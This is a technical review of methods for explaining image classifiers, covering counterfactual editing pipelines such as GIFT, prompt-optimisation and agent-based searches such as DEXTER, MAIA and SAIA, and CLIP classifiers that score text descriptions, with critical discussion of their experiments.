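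With two labels, the identity always holds because each picture whose label changes adds one to the first count if the change favours class 1, or to the second if it favours class 0. The two measures are useful together because a CaCE of zero can mean either that the edits changed no labels or that they changed equally many in each direction.

PNS also combines two rates that can differ a lot. Suppose 40 of the 50 pictures with the concept had label 1, and 40 of the 50 without it had label 0. Removing the concept then changed half of the first 40 labels to 0 (20 of 40), but adding it changed only a quarter of the second 40 to 1 (10 of 40).

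### From counterfactual images to a rule

GIFT arrives at its explanations in four stages:

1. A generator takes a set of pictures and makes a counterfactual image from each, changing it as little as possible until the label flips. The experiments used about 100 pairs for one dataset and 150 for another.
2. A captioning model compares the two versions and describes what changed, for example that a lane "was clear" and now has a taxi in it.
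3. A language model reads all the descriptions, along with the direction of each label change, and proposes general rules.
4. A question-answering model decides which test pictures contain the concept in each rule. An image editor then adds or removes the concept, and the system computes CaCE and PNS.

The third stage is necessary because a single pair is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turned brown and the label changed from 1 to 0, the classifier could have been responding to red objects in general or only to red metal ones. It could also have been using brown objects as evidence for class 0. Comparing many pairs rules out some of these explanations.

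The third-stage prompt identifies the classes only as 0 and 1, so GIFT's rules don't depend on the class name, unlike the phrases of TEXTER and FaithTrace. GIFT could discover a website's logo on the heron photographs if the generator can erase the logo and the captioning model mentions its removal.

Because edits are expensive, the fourth stage begins with a cheaper filter called directed information:

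$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

*H(c)* is the uncertainty about whether a picture contains the concept, and *I(c;y)* is how much knowing the label reduces that uncertainty. Suppose half of the pictures have the label "heron", and a lake appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. Then *H(c)* is 1 bit and *I(c;y)* is 0.28 bits, so the directed information is 28%. Despite its name, directed information measures only association.

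### Hidden rules in synthetic scenes

The first test used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects of different shapes, colours and materials. Zablocki and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer (ViT) for each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object", making 12 classifiers in total. All 12 were at least 96.3% accurate, so each rule is a good account of what its two classifiers had learned. GIFT ranked the true rule first in its final list for 11 of the 12.

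The failure occurred with the ResNet-34 that detected red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but never combined them. When the researchers tried the combination by hand, it scored highest. The table gives percentages for this case and parts of two others.

| True rule and classifier | Proposed rule | Directed information | CaCE | PNS for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
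| red metal object, ResNet-34 | red object | 46.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| red metal object, ResNet-34 | metal object | 3.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| red metal object, ResNet-34 | red metal object (by hand) | 65.5 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| red metal object, ViT | red metal object | 63.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| red metal object, ViT | rubber object | 1.3 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| metal object, ViT | metal object | 83.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
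| metal object, ViT | red metal object | 14.7 | 36.4 | 36.9 |

These results reflect the first three stages more than the edits. In two of the 11 successes, the language model proposed only one rule, so there was nothing to rank. In the other nine, directed information would have put the same rule first without any edits. Colours and materials occur in CLEVR more or less at random, so whatever correlates with the label is usually also its cause. The rules also suited the system. The researchers left out shape and size because their captioning model could not describe changes in them.

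When the researchers replaced the descriptions of changes with separate captions for the two pictures in each pair, the language model proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. With descriptions of changes, it could propose the true rule from as few as three pairs.

### Why a true rule scores below 100%

The true rules on CLEVR had CaCE scores between 24.2% and 71.7%. If every edit had worked, their scores would have been close to 100%. For example, removing all the metal objects from a scene would have changed its label from 1 to 0, and adding one would have changed it from 0 to 1.

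Failed edits probably account for much of the shortfall. If the editor succeeded in 70 of 100 removals and 50 of 100 additions, a perfect rule would score 60%. Rules about a single material scored lowest, from 24.2% to 37.4%, while those about a single colour scored above 62%. CLEVR scenes have up to ten objects but only two materials, so they often contain several metal objects. Removal fails if the editor misses one.

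Errors by the model that detects the concept also lower the score. If it misses a metal object and the editor adds another, the classifier's label was already 1 and does not change. If the detector puts one picture in five in the wrong group, a perfect rule can score only about 80%. But for the ResNet-34 classifier for metal objects, directed information was 88.9% and CaCE only 24.2%. The detector must have agreed closely with that classifier, so faulty edits are the more likely cause of the low CaCE.

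On ordinary photographs, a rule can also be true but incomplete. If a classifier requires a red metal object, for example, the rule "red object" leaves out the material, and adding a red rubber ball to an image will not change the label.

The scores are therefore hard to compare between classifiers. "Metal object" was a complete and correct explanation of one classifier and scored 24.2%, while the incomplete "red object" scored 42.9% for another. Comparing explanations of the same classifier is safer, but their scores can be close. For the vision transformer that detected metal, "metal object" scored one percentage point higher than "red metal object", a difference of about two pictures in 200.

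Zablocki and colleagues suggest that the gap between PNS and CaCE can help, because a true or overly specific rule should never change labels in the wrong direction. They state that the gap for such rules was always 0.5 points or less, but in their full results the overly specific rule "cyan cube" had a gap of 1.0 for a classifier that detected any cyan object. The incomplete rule "red object" had a gap of 0.5 for one of the red-metal classifiers, so a threshold of 0.5 would not separate good rules from bad ones.

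Irrelevant concepts do not score zero either. "Rubber object" had a CaCE of 8.6% for the vision transformer that detected red metal objects, although a rubber object can never count as one. Perhaps the editor sometimes damaged a red metal object while removing its neighbours. Editing alone may therefore produce an effect of several points, even in scenes this simple.

### Signs of age

The next classifier sorted celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection into "old" and "young". GIFT generated 27 candidate concepts associated with "old", and the researchers edited pictures only for the six whose directed information was at least 15%.

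| Concept | Directed information (%) | CaCE (%) | PNS for "old" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.5 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 26.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Receding hairline | 29.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Glasses and hairline | 61.4 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 65.6 | 26.8 | 28.9 |

Here the edits did change the ranking. A receding hairline had the strongest association of any single concept but the smallest effect. Its figures work out to ten of the 200 test labels moving in the expected direction and six in the opposite one, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. The strong association may come partly from the detector. If the question-answering model tends to report a receding hairline whenever a man looks old, its answers will match the age classifier's labels even if neither model uses the hairline.

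Glasses had the largest effect of any single concept. Zablocki and colleagues think this reflects a bias in the training data, where glasses are associated with old age. Because the other concepts had low scores, they conclude that the classifier doesn't rely too much on any one attribute. Weak edits could also produce low scores, for example if the editor barely moved the hairline.

Combining concepts raised the scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. Glasses alone had an effect of 11.5% and hairline alone 2.0%, but together they had an effect of 24.6%. Either these features work together in the classifier, or the larger edits altered the face in other ways that affected the scores. Repainting the same areas without changing the hairline or adding glasses would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such control.

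The 15% threshold could also exclude relevant attributes before they are tested. Grey hair was at 12.3%, so the researchers never tested it by editing images. On CLEVR, where they tested every proposal, "metal object" had a directed information of only 3.6% for the failed case. The threshold they used for faces would have excluded it, although it became half of the rule they later put together by hand.

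### A planted bias in driving scenes

The most realistic test used a classifier that predicts whether a car can turn right, based on street scenes from BDD-OIA, a set of images from cars' front cameras. Zemni and colleagues had previously trained it on altered data so that vehicles in the left lane would make it predict "cannot turn right".

GIFT ended with three explanations for that answer. "Dense traffic" had the highest CaCE, at 51%. The planted bias, "dense traffic in the left lane", came second at 45%, and "dense traffic close to the car" came third at 27%. The first two overlap, because an editor who adds dense traffic will often put some of it in the left lane. Adding vehicles only to the right lane would have shown how much of the 51% was due to traffic in the left lane.

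Zablocki and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what the discovery depended on:

| What produced the explanation | Did it identify the left-lane bias? |
|---|---|
| Language model guessing from a description of the task | no |
| People looking at pictures and the classifier's labels | no |
| Separate captions in place of descriptions of changes | no |
| People looking at counterfactual images | 65% of them did |
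| Complete system | yes |

Without the counterfactual images, the language model made obvious guesses, such as rush hour, bad weather and "No Right Turn" signs. The first row of the table therefore supports the worry that a list of likely features will omit an unlikely cause.

The figures for people come from a user study by Zemni and colleagues. About a third of the participants missed the bias even with the counterfactual images in front of them, which is a good argument for putting the changes into words. But 65% is a rate among many people, while the "yes" in the last row is a single result on one planted bias. A person reading the system's answer also still has to notice that traffic on the left should not prevent a right turn.

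The captioning prompt may have encouraged the model to mention left lanes. It contained one manually written example, based on a randomly chosen pair. In the first line of that example, the left lane "was clear, now blocked by a car". The comparison with separate captions doesn't rule this out, because it used a different captioning model and gave it no such example. The complete system needed at least 20 pairs to identify the bias reliably, compared with three on CLEVR, because the descriptions of street scenes contained more errors.

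### When the edit changes more than the concept

GIFT calls counterfactual images faithful by nature, because the classifier's output determines when the label has changed. This holds for the edit as a whole. If a generator moves a car, brightens the dashboard and repaints the road before the label changes, the three changes together were enough, but one of them alone may have caused the new label. Later edits are needed to identify which one, and they also depend on an image model.

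An image generator learns what usually appears together, so it can add things nobody asked for. Goyal and colleagues point out that a generator asked for a bicycle may also draw a car if the two often appeared together in its training pictures. They measured the problem on two sets of images that they could also edit exactly. One contained the coloured bars, and the other contained photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with the same cut-out object pasted in.

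They tried two ways of estimating the effect with a generator. The first compares two generated images that differ only in the concept. The second compares an original picture with a generated version in which the concept has changed, so it is closer to explaining a particular prediction. The percentages are the shares of pictures in each class that contain the concept, which is either a red bar or a pasted object.

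| Training pictures | True CaCE | Two generated images | Original and generated image | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Comparing two generated images measured the effect well. Comparing an original with a generated image missed about half of the effect in the strongly biased sets and nearly all of it in the third row, possibly because a generated image differs from a photograph in many small ways, which cancel out only if both images come from the generator. The generator dates from 2019 and newer ones produce far better images, but a test of an explanation still has to start from the original picture.

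Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks on an estimated effect when the true effect is unknown. The first treats the class itself as the concept, because turning a 3 into an 8 should have a large effect on a digit classifier. In their test on coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second adds a meaningless mark to a random half of the pictures, which should have almost no effect. Their mark had an effect of 0.003. Passing both checks doesn't prove that an estimate is right, but failing one suggests that it is badly wrong.

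In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue against using generators at all, because doing so explains one black box with another and makes it hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's effects. Their method, which has no generator, starts with a brain scan that the classifier labelled healthy. It finds a similar scan labelled as showing a tumour, along with the pixels that were enough for that label. It then shifts the values in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those of the tumour pixels, step by step, until the label changes.

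The result may look nothing like a real tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because an auditor would want to know if a medically meaningless edit changes the label. But a patch of altered grey values doesn't correspond to any named feature, so the method can test whether a region matters but not whether "irregular border" describes it correctly. Testing a phrase requires an edit that a person would describe with that phrase, and most concepts need an image model to make such an edit.

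### Redundant cues

Even a perfect edit can fail to reveal a redundant cause. If the classifier accepts either the bird's shape or a lake, removing the lake won't change the prediction while the bird's shape remains.

Adding a concept as well as removing it helps with this. The table below compares three possible classifiers that use the lake differently.

| Classifier outputs "heron" if the picture has | Remove the lake from a picture with bird and lake | Add a lake to a picture with neither |
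|---|---|---|
| a lake | label changes | label changes |
| a bird or a lake | no change | label changes |
| a bird and a lake | no change in the bird, but label changes | no change |

The separate rates for removal and addition can therefore distinguish a redundant cue from one that works only in combination. A single CaCE or PNS figure does not show this difference, and it depends on which pictures are tested. If all 100 test pictures show a heron in a lake, both CaCE and PNS for the lake are zero for the classifier that accepts either cue. Suppose instead that 40 pictures show a heron in a lake, 10 a heron on a lawn, 10 an empty lake and 40 an empty lawn. Removing the water changes the label of the 10 empty lakes, and adding water changes the label of the 40 empty lawns, so the lake's PNS for "heron" is 0.50 for the same classifier.

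This helps with rules about the whole classifier, but not with the explanation of a single picture that already contains both cues. An editor has to remove those cues together. Kelly and colleagues cover this case by defining a "sufficient" explanation as a smallest set of pixels that keeps the label when a mask hides everything else. A "complete" explanation must also change the label when the mask hides that set instead. For the heron in the lake, the bird alone is sufficient, and so is the water, but a complete explanation has to include parts of both.

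The number of combinations grows quickly, however. With 27 concepts, as in the age experiment, there are 351 pairs and 2,925 triples. Zablocki and colleagues have the user pick promising combinations by hand. They also tried having a language model explore the combinations using the scores as feedback, but their first attempts were unsatisfactory.

### Concepts that depend on one another

CaCE treats concepts as independent, although in the world one feature often affects another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a causal model of how concepts influence each other, for example that age affects hair colour. An image generator turns a list of concepts into a picture, and the classifier then labels it.

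Their measure is the probability of sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(\hat y_{do(z=1)}=1\mid z=0,\ \hat y=0\big)$$

Here *z* is the concept and *ŷ* is the classifier's label. The formula gives the probability that adding the concept would produce the label, among pictures that have neither. When *z* changes, the causal model also updates everything that depends on *z*.

In one experiment, a classifier judged whether faces were attractive. For young women without makeup whom it had labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410. The probability was 0.353 when the researchers treated all concepts as independent. The difference arises because, in their causal model, makeup also makes a pointed nose and arched eyebrows more likely, and the classifier responded to the nose.

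The higher figure estimates how the output would change if such a person put on makeup, with all the usual consequences for her appearance, while the lower one estimates the effect of changing the makeup and keeping the other concepts fixed. The lower figure is the right one for checking whether the word "makeup" in an explanation names a cause of the output, because the higher one also includes the effect of changes to the nose.

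The higher figure also depends on assumptions that data alone can't settle. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the direction of many of the causal links, and they treated age and gender as independent, although the two are related in the data. They acknowledge this and compute the range of answers that the data and the chosen links allow. For makeup, the range was 0.401 to 0.442, but other links could have given a different range.

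Their image generator has only two settings for age, young and old, so when set to keep a person young, it may make someone who is nearly old look younger. The label can then change because of the age adjustment, and the explanation will wrongly attribute the new label to the concept that was supposed to change.

Bjøru and colleagues also tested an age classifier on CelebA, and their results differ from GIFT's. Adding grey hair to people labelled young changed the label with probability 0.318, while adding glasses did so with probability 0.002. In the GIFT experiment, glasses were the strongest concept, and grey hair did not pass the filter. The two teams used different classifiers, image editors and measures. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of their grey-haired images may have contributed to the changed labels. The measures could also explain part of the difference, because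 theirs considers only additions to young-looking faces, while GIFT's includes removals from old-looking ones. Running both editors on both classifiers, and counting removals and additions separately, would show whether the disagreement comes from the classifiers or the tests.

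## Searching for a classifier's hidden cues automatically

Image editing can test whether adding glasses makes a classifier rate a face as older, but someone must first suggest glasses as a possible cue. GIFT drew its candidate cues from counterfactual images. Other systems search more freely by generating or selecting images, recording the classifier's scores, and writing a general description of what it responds to. A single prediction isn't enough to check such a description, so researchers mostly test these systems on classifiers with a planted cue, where they know the right answer in advance.

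### Optimising a prompt

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, describe a system that needs the classifier but none of its training pictures. To investigate one class, it works as follows:

1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, receives the phrase "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", with several more blanks. In front of the phrase sits a soft prompt, a list of 768 adjustable numbers. Nothing else in the system changes during the search.
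2. BERT chooses a word for each blank, and Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed phrase.
3. The classifier scores the picture. The system works backwards through the image generator and BERT to find how the soft prompt should change to raise the probability of the target class.
4. The search continues for up to 5,000 rounds and collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class.
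5. GPT-4o mini describes each picture in one sentence. A second instance reads the 50 sentences and writes the report.

The signal that reached the soft prompt in the third step was too weak to guide the search by itself. DEXTER therefore remembers, for each blank, the word with the best average record so far, and also trains the soft prompt to make BERT choose that word again. For one class, the quantity to minimise is

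$$L=-\log p_c-\sum_i \log s_i(y_i)$$

where *p_c* is the classifier's probability for the class, *y_i* the remembered word for blank *i*, and *s_i*(*y_i*) the probability that BERT gives it. The second term matters a great deal. With it, the classifier assigned 75.4% of the pictures drawn from the final prompts to the target class, and without it only 11.8%.

That figure comes from a test on 30 ImageNet classes. An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, had examined the five internal features most important for each class. All five were spurious in 15 of the classes and belonged to the object in the other 15. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 pictures per class from each kind of prompt and counted how many the classifier gave the target label.

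| Source of the prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier system | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

Almost all of DEXTER's gain over the class name comes from the spurious classes. This makes sense because "a picture of a tiger" already describes what a tiger detector looks for, but the class name "snorkel" leaves out the surroundings that a classifier may partly rely on to recognise snorkels. The results varied widely between classes, and DEXTER's standard deviation on the spurious ones was 31 points.

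A prompt that produces the label does not always explain the prediction. In one search for "patio", the chosen word moved from "head" through "window" and "courtyard" to "patio" itself, which reveals nothing about the classifier. DEXTER can also find only cues that common words can describe and Stable Diffusion can generate. It would probably miss a website's logo in the corner of the heron photographs.

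Waterbirds gives better evidence, because the background bias is in the training data and the classifiers' accuracies show its effect. DEXTER ran four searches per class, each for a single new word. For landbirds it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". All eight words describe surroundings. For a classifier of blonde hair trained on CelebA, where few blonde people are men, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Woman" and "girl" point to the gender bias, but "person" and "head" would fit any portrait.

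Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training pictures into groups and retrained the classifiers to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds and 91.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after standard training. Retraining with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%, so the words separated the pictures well enough to be useful. Unlike the search, the retraining needed the dataset. The best competing method on Waterbirds, LADDER, which starts from the data, reached 92.4%.

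### When the report goes further than the pictures

The classifier guided the search that produced the words, but a language model writes the report using only captions of the accepted pictures, not the rejected ones. If Stable Diffusion nearly always draws herons in water, most of the 50 accepted pictures will contain water, and the report will mention it even if the neck alone is enough for the classifier. A simple control would be to caption ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures of herons and count only features that are more common among the accepted pictures as findings about the classifier.

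Carnemolla and colleagues tested one kind of outside influence by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The mean success rate hardly changed, at 76.8% compared with 75.4%. This shows that the search recovers from a bad start, but it doesn't test the influence of an image generator's biases.

DEXTER's reports were tested on two classifiers trained to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One classifier's training set was balanced, while the other's was deliberately biased, with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER wrote a report on each class of each classifier. 100 crowd workers, who knew which classifier was biased, then rated how accurately the reports identified whether the bias was present.

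| Class and training set | What the report concludes about gender | What else it objects to | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29, too many men | men slightly overrepresented | skin tones, idealised facial features | 4.20 |
| 20–29, balanced | no significant bias | nothing | 3.89 |
| 50–59, too many women | mostly women | youthful looks, light skin, serious expressions | 4.10 |
| 50–59, balanced | no bias found | serious expressions | 3.88 |

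All four verdicts on gender are right, which is encouraging for such a small test. But the first report lists gender last, after two biases that nobody planted, so a developer who didn't know the right answer would probably investigate skin tone first. The captioning instructions partly explain this, because they require "ethnicity features and age features" whenever the picture shows a person. Skin colour was therefore bound to appear in the captions, whatever the classifier used.

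The report on the older class also explains the youthful faces as a possible result of societal standards that equate youth with attractiveness. Fifty captions cannot support a claim about society's influence on a classifier. The image generator might simply be one that rarely draws older people unless asked. The instructions also require each report to end with a verdict on whether the class is biased, so GPT-4o mini could not say that the pictures were inconclusive. The crowd workers knew about the planted bias, so they could credit a mention of men, but they had no information that would let them mark down a claim about skin tone.

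Carnemolla and colleagues also compared the reports with others that the same pipeline wrote from the actual training pictures, and found an average similarity of 0.90. This comparison measures how faithfully a report describes the training data, so a report that described an imbalance in the data would score well even if the classifier had ignored it.

For their most direct check, Carnemolla and colleagues returned to the 30 ImageNet classes. GPT-4o mini extracted up to five visual phrases from each report, and they added these to the prompt "a picture of a" plus the class name. The share of pictures that got the target label rose from 64.7% to 81.1% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 7 to 25 points). It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 3. The share for "rifle" fell from 85% to 68% when the prompt mentioned people in dark clothing, and they count this as the one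 clear hallucination.

The check ties the reports to the classifier's behaviour, but several of the added phrases merely clarify the object. The largest gain, 81 points, came from adding "women wearing miniskirts" to "a picture of a miniskirt". The prompt "a picture of a puck" never produced the right label, but mentioning ice hockey raised the success rate to 79%, perhaps because Stable Diffusion then drew the right kind of puck. The most convincing case is "space bar", a label the classifier gave to 6% of pictures from the plain prompt and 57% once the prompt asked for grid layouts with framed artworks. That cue would be hard to guess from the class name, and a grid looks a little like a keyboard.

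### Agents that run their own experiments

DEXTER's language model cannot go back and generate a new image to resolve a doubt. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a system that can, called MAIA. It gives the vision-language model GPT-4V a set of tools, which the model operates by writing short programs. MAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure the response to each. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse to test whether a neuron responded to the horns. It keeps forming and testing hypotheses until it settles on a description.

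Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. Other language models used each description to choose pictures that should excite the neuron, and the researchers measured whether the pictures excited it. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than those from MILAN, a tool that captions the pictures that excite a neuron most, and often as well as those written by human experts with the same tools as MAIA. The researchers warned that MAIA still needed human guidance, because it tended towards confirmation bias and tended to draw conclusions from a few pictures. To limit the confirmation bias, they let MAIA ask a new instance of GPT-4V that had not been given the current hypothesis to describe the results.

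In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a stage in which the agent tests its own conclusions. Their agent, SAIA, first investigates a classifier much as MAIA would, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it reaches a conclusion, for example that a classifier scores teddy bears higher in educational settings, a separate language model writes prompts for 20 test pictures of teddy bears, ten in educational settings and ten in other settings. If the classifier's average scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA is given the pictures, the scores and its own conclusion, now attributed to "a fellow scientist", and starts again. In this example, it then noticed that the high-scoring pictures showed bears with children, whether or not the setting was educational. SAIA can take up to ten rounds but usually stops after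 two to four.

### Planting the cue

To find out whether such conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues assembled 130 classifiers with known preferences of 18 types, such as colour, material, surroundings, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. They did not train these classifiers. Each one combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the cue. For a bus classifier that prefers red, with *O(x)* as the detector's score for picture *x*, the output is

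$$f(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{if the bus is red}\\(1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if the bus is another colour}\\ \text{a low random score} & \text{if there is no bus}\end{cases}$$

A higher *α* means a stronger preference. If a red bus scores 0.8, the same bus in blue scores 0.8 × (1 − *α*), which is 0.08 when *α* is 0.9 and 0.4 when *α* is 0.5. The paper calls *α* itself the multiplier, but it also associates higher values with stronger reliance, which requires multiplying by 1 − *α*.

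The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 new pictures for which the description predicts the outcome. Ten of the pictures should score high if the description is right, and ten should score low. SAIA's scores rose over successive rounds, ended above those of MAIA and a MILAN-style method, and came close to those of the true descriptions. SAIA has an advantage because it revises its answers using nearly the same test. To account for this, Li and colleagues added a baseline that ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept the description with the highest score. SAIA also beat this baseline, so its lead does not come only from having more attempts.

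A description can predict the classifier's scores well and still name the wrong cue. Suppose an agent concludes that the water-dependent classifier gives higher scores to herons "wading among reeds". If the ten high-scoring pictures show herons in water with reeds and the ten others show herons on lawns, the description could score 100% even though reeds are irrelevant. A picture of a heron among reeds on dry ground would expose the error.

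A planted cue allows a stricter test because the researchers can compare each description with the truth. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two candidate descriptions was closer in meaning to the true one. For strong preferences, it chose SAIA's over each rival's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This modest lead is relative, so it does not measure how many of SAIA's 130 descriptions were correct.

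The clearest counts come from ten extra classifiers, each with two planted cues. Five gave a full score only if both cues were present, for example if a bench was wooden and on a beach. The other five gave a full score if either cue was present.

| Classifier gives a full score for | Agent | Found both cues | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cues together | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
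| both cues together | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| either cue | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| either cue | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 2 | 3 |

Self-reflection evidently helped when the classifier required both cues, because test pictures with only one got low scores, which showed that something was missing. Both agents failed when the cues were redundant, as single edits do. SAIA found neither cue in three of the five cases, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that it stops after finding one doesn't explain those failures. An example in their appendix suggests a better explanation, that SAIA can settle on a feature that correlates with a cue. For the classifier that accepts wooden benches or beaches, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which are often wooden.

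Some of the 130 classifiers respond more strongly to unusual combinations, such as a tie worn by a woman or an apron worn by a man. An agent that only repeated stereotypes would fail on these. SAIA scored lower on them than on the stereotypical versions, probably because of its language model's built-in assumptions, but its scores improved over the rounds. The image generator makes the task harder because it nearly always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. When Li and colleagues skewed the generator towards men or women, SAIA still identified that a tie classifier responded more strongly to men, though it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men.

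Every classifier in the benchmark has a planted cue, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. SAIA's instructions are to "reveal biases", and they include two example answers, one describing a preference for white dogs and the other a preference for surfboards on a beach. White objects and beach settings are both among the planted cues. An agent that always expects a bias, and has seen examples of the right kind, should do well on this benchmark. The DEXTER study includes a small example of the missing control, an age classifier trained on a balanced dataset.

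### Classifiers without an answer key

Tests with planted cues can show that a method names the right cue when there is one strong cue, but an ordinary classifier probably has many weak ones. Even the milder preference in Li and colleagues' benchmark halves the score when the cue is absent, and SAIA's predictiveness was lower with that preference than with the strong version.

Weak cues are hard to find with 20 pictures. If a description has no bearing on the classifier, each picture has an even chance of matching it, and the description will match at least 14 of the 20 about 6% of the time. An agent that tries ten such descriptions has a 45% chance that at least one will match 14 or more. SAIA's stopping rule uses average scores rather than matches, but it has the same problem. If no description passes in ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that fitted best. Testing that description on a few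 hundred new pictures would take little extra work and would rule out most descriptions that fitted by chance.

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to CLIP and to YOLOv8, an object detector used here for driving scenes. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers then collected real photographs with and without each attribute. Pedestrian scores averaged 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, compared with 0.54 and 0.33 for generated pictures. CLIP's scores for wine glasses differed by only 0.01 on real photographs. All five differences were in the predicted direction, which is good evidence of an association. But pedestrians on crosswalks may also be nearer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars, so the scores don't establish that YOLOv8 relies on the crosswalk itself. Erasing the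 crosswalk from the same photographs would test whether it does.

Work from 2026 has simplified the search and applied it more to parts of networks than to whole classifiers. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) object that DEXTER must compute gradients through its image generator, which ties it to older generators and takes a lot of memory. In their system, a small language model is given a list of concepts with their scores for one neuron, proposes a new concept, and receives the neuron's average response to five generated pictures of it. After ten rounds, it also proposes a summary of the three best concepts. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the proposed summary was "physical exercise".

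LINE's scores depend heavily on the test pictures. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its labels scored 0.97 on a benchmark that measures how often a neuron responds more to generated pictures of the label than to control pictures, compared with 0.88 for the best earlier method. But the correlation between a neuron's response to a picture and the picture's similarity to the label was only 0.08, though this was still the highest of the four methods. A low correlation is not surprising, because similarity scores are noisy and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Still, it suggests that a label can describe something that reliably excites a neuron and yet account for little of what the neuron does.

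*AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses a version of MAIA to label the concepts in its models. The agent's instructions are to prefer experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time and to stop when it is confident, or after at most 25 rounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues had warned two years earlier about confident conclusions drawn from a few pictures.

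## Classifiers that decide by scoring text descriptions

MAIA, SAIA and DEXTER describe classifiers that work without words, so their descriptions can always be wrong. Other researchers build the descriptions into the classifier. It scores the picture for descriptions such as "large round eyes" and computes the label from those scores alone, so the scores cause the label by construction. Anyone can see how much each score contributed, or change a score and calculate the new label, without an aligner or an image editor.

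### Averaging over descriptions

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, built such a classifier out of CLIP without further training. GPT-3 receives the name of each class and lists visual features that would help to recognise it in a photo. The score of class *c* for picture *x* is the average

$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

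where *D(c)* is the list of descriptions for the class, |*D(c)*| is its length, and *φ(d,x)* is CLIP's score for how well description *d* fits the picture. The class with the highest average becomes the label.

The project page of Menon and Vondrick gives these scores for three classes on one picture:

| Class | Scores of its descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ceviche | 28.7, 28.5, 28.2, 28.0, 27.6 | 28.17 |
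| cannoli | 27.6, 25.4, 25.0, 25.0, 24.7 | 25.54 |
| bibimbap | 25.2, 24.5, 21.6, 21.6 | 23.22 |

The score of 28.5 is for "a dish of seafood". If that score had been 10 points lower, ceviche's average would have fallen by 2 points and stayed ahead of cannoli's. If it had been 15 points lower, cannoli would have overtaken ceviche. These causal claims about the output follow from simple arithmetic.

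The meaning of the scores is less certain. "Marinated in citrus juice" scored 27.6, although a marinade is hardly visible in a photograph. CLIP receives each description together with the class name, in this case as "ceviche which is marinated in citrus juice". Menon and Vondrick include the name because descriptions are relative. For example, a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. But including the name means that every score for a class also measures how well the picture fits the name, so a picture of a heron could score well on "heron which has a long neck" because of the word "heron".

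They write that the method lets us know that the model labeled a picture "tiger" because it saw stripes rather than a tail. Their main evidence is accuracy. With ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, accuracy rose from 58.46% to 62.97% on ImageNet but only from 51.95% to 52.57% on the CUB bird dataset.

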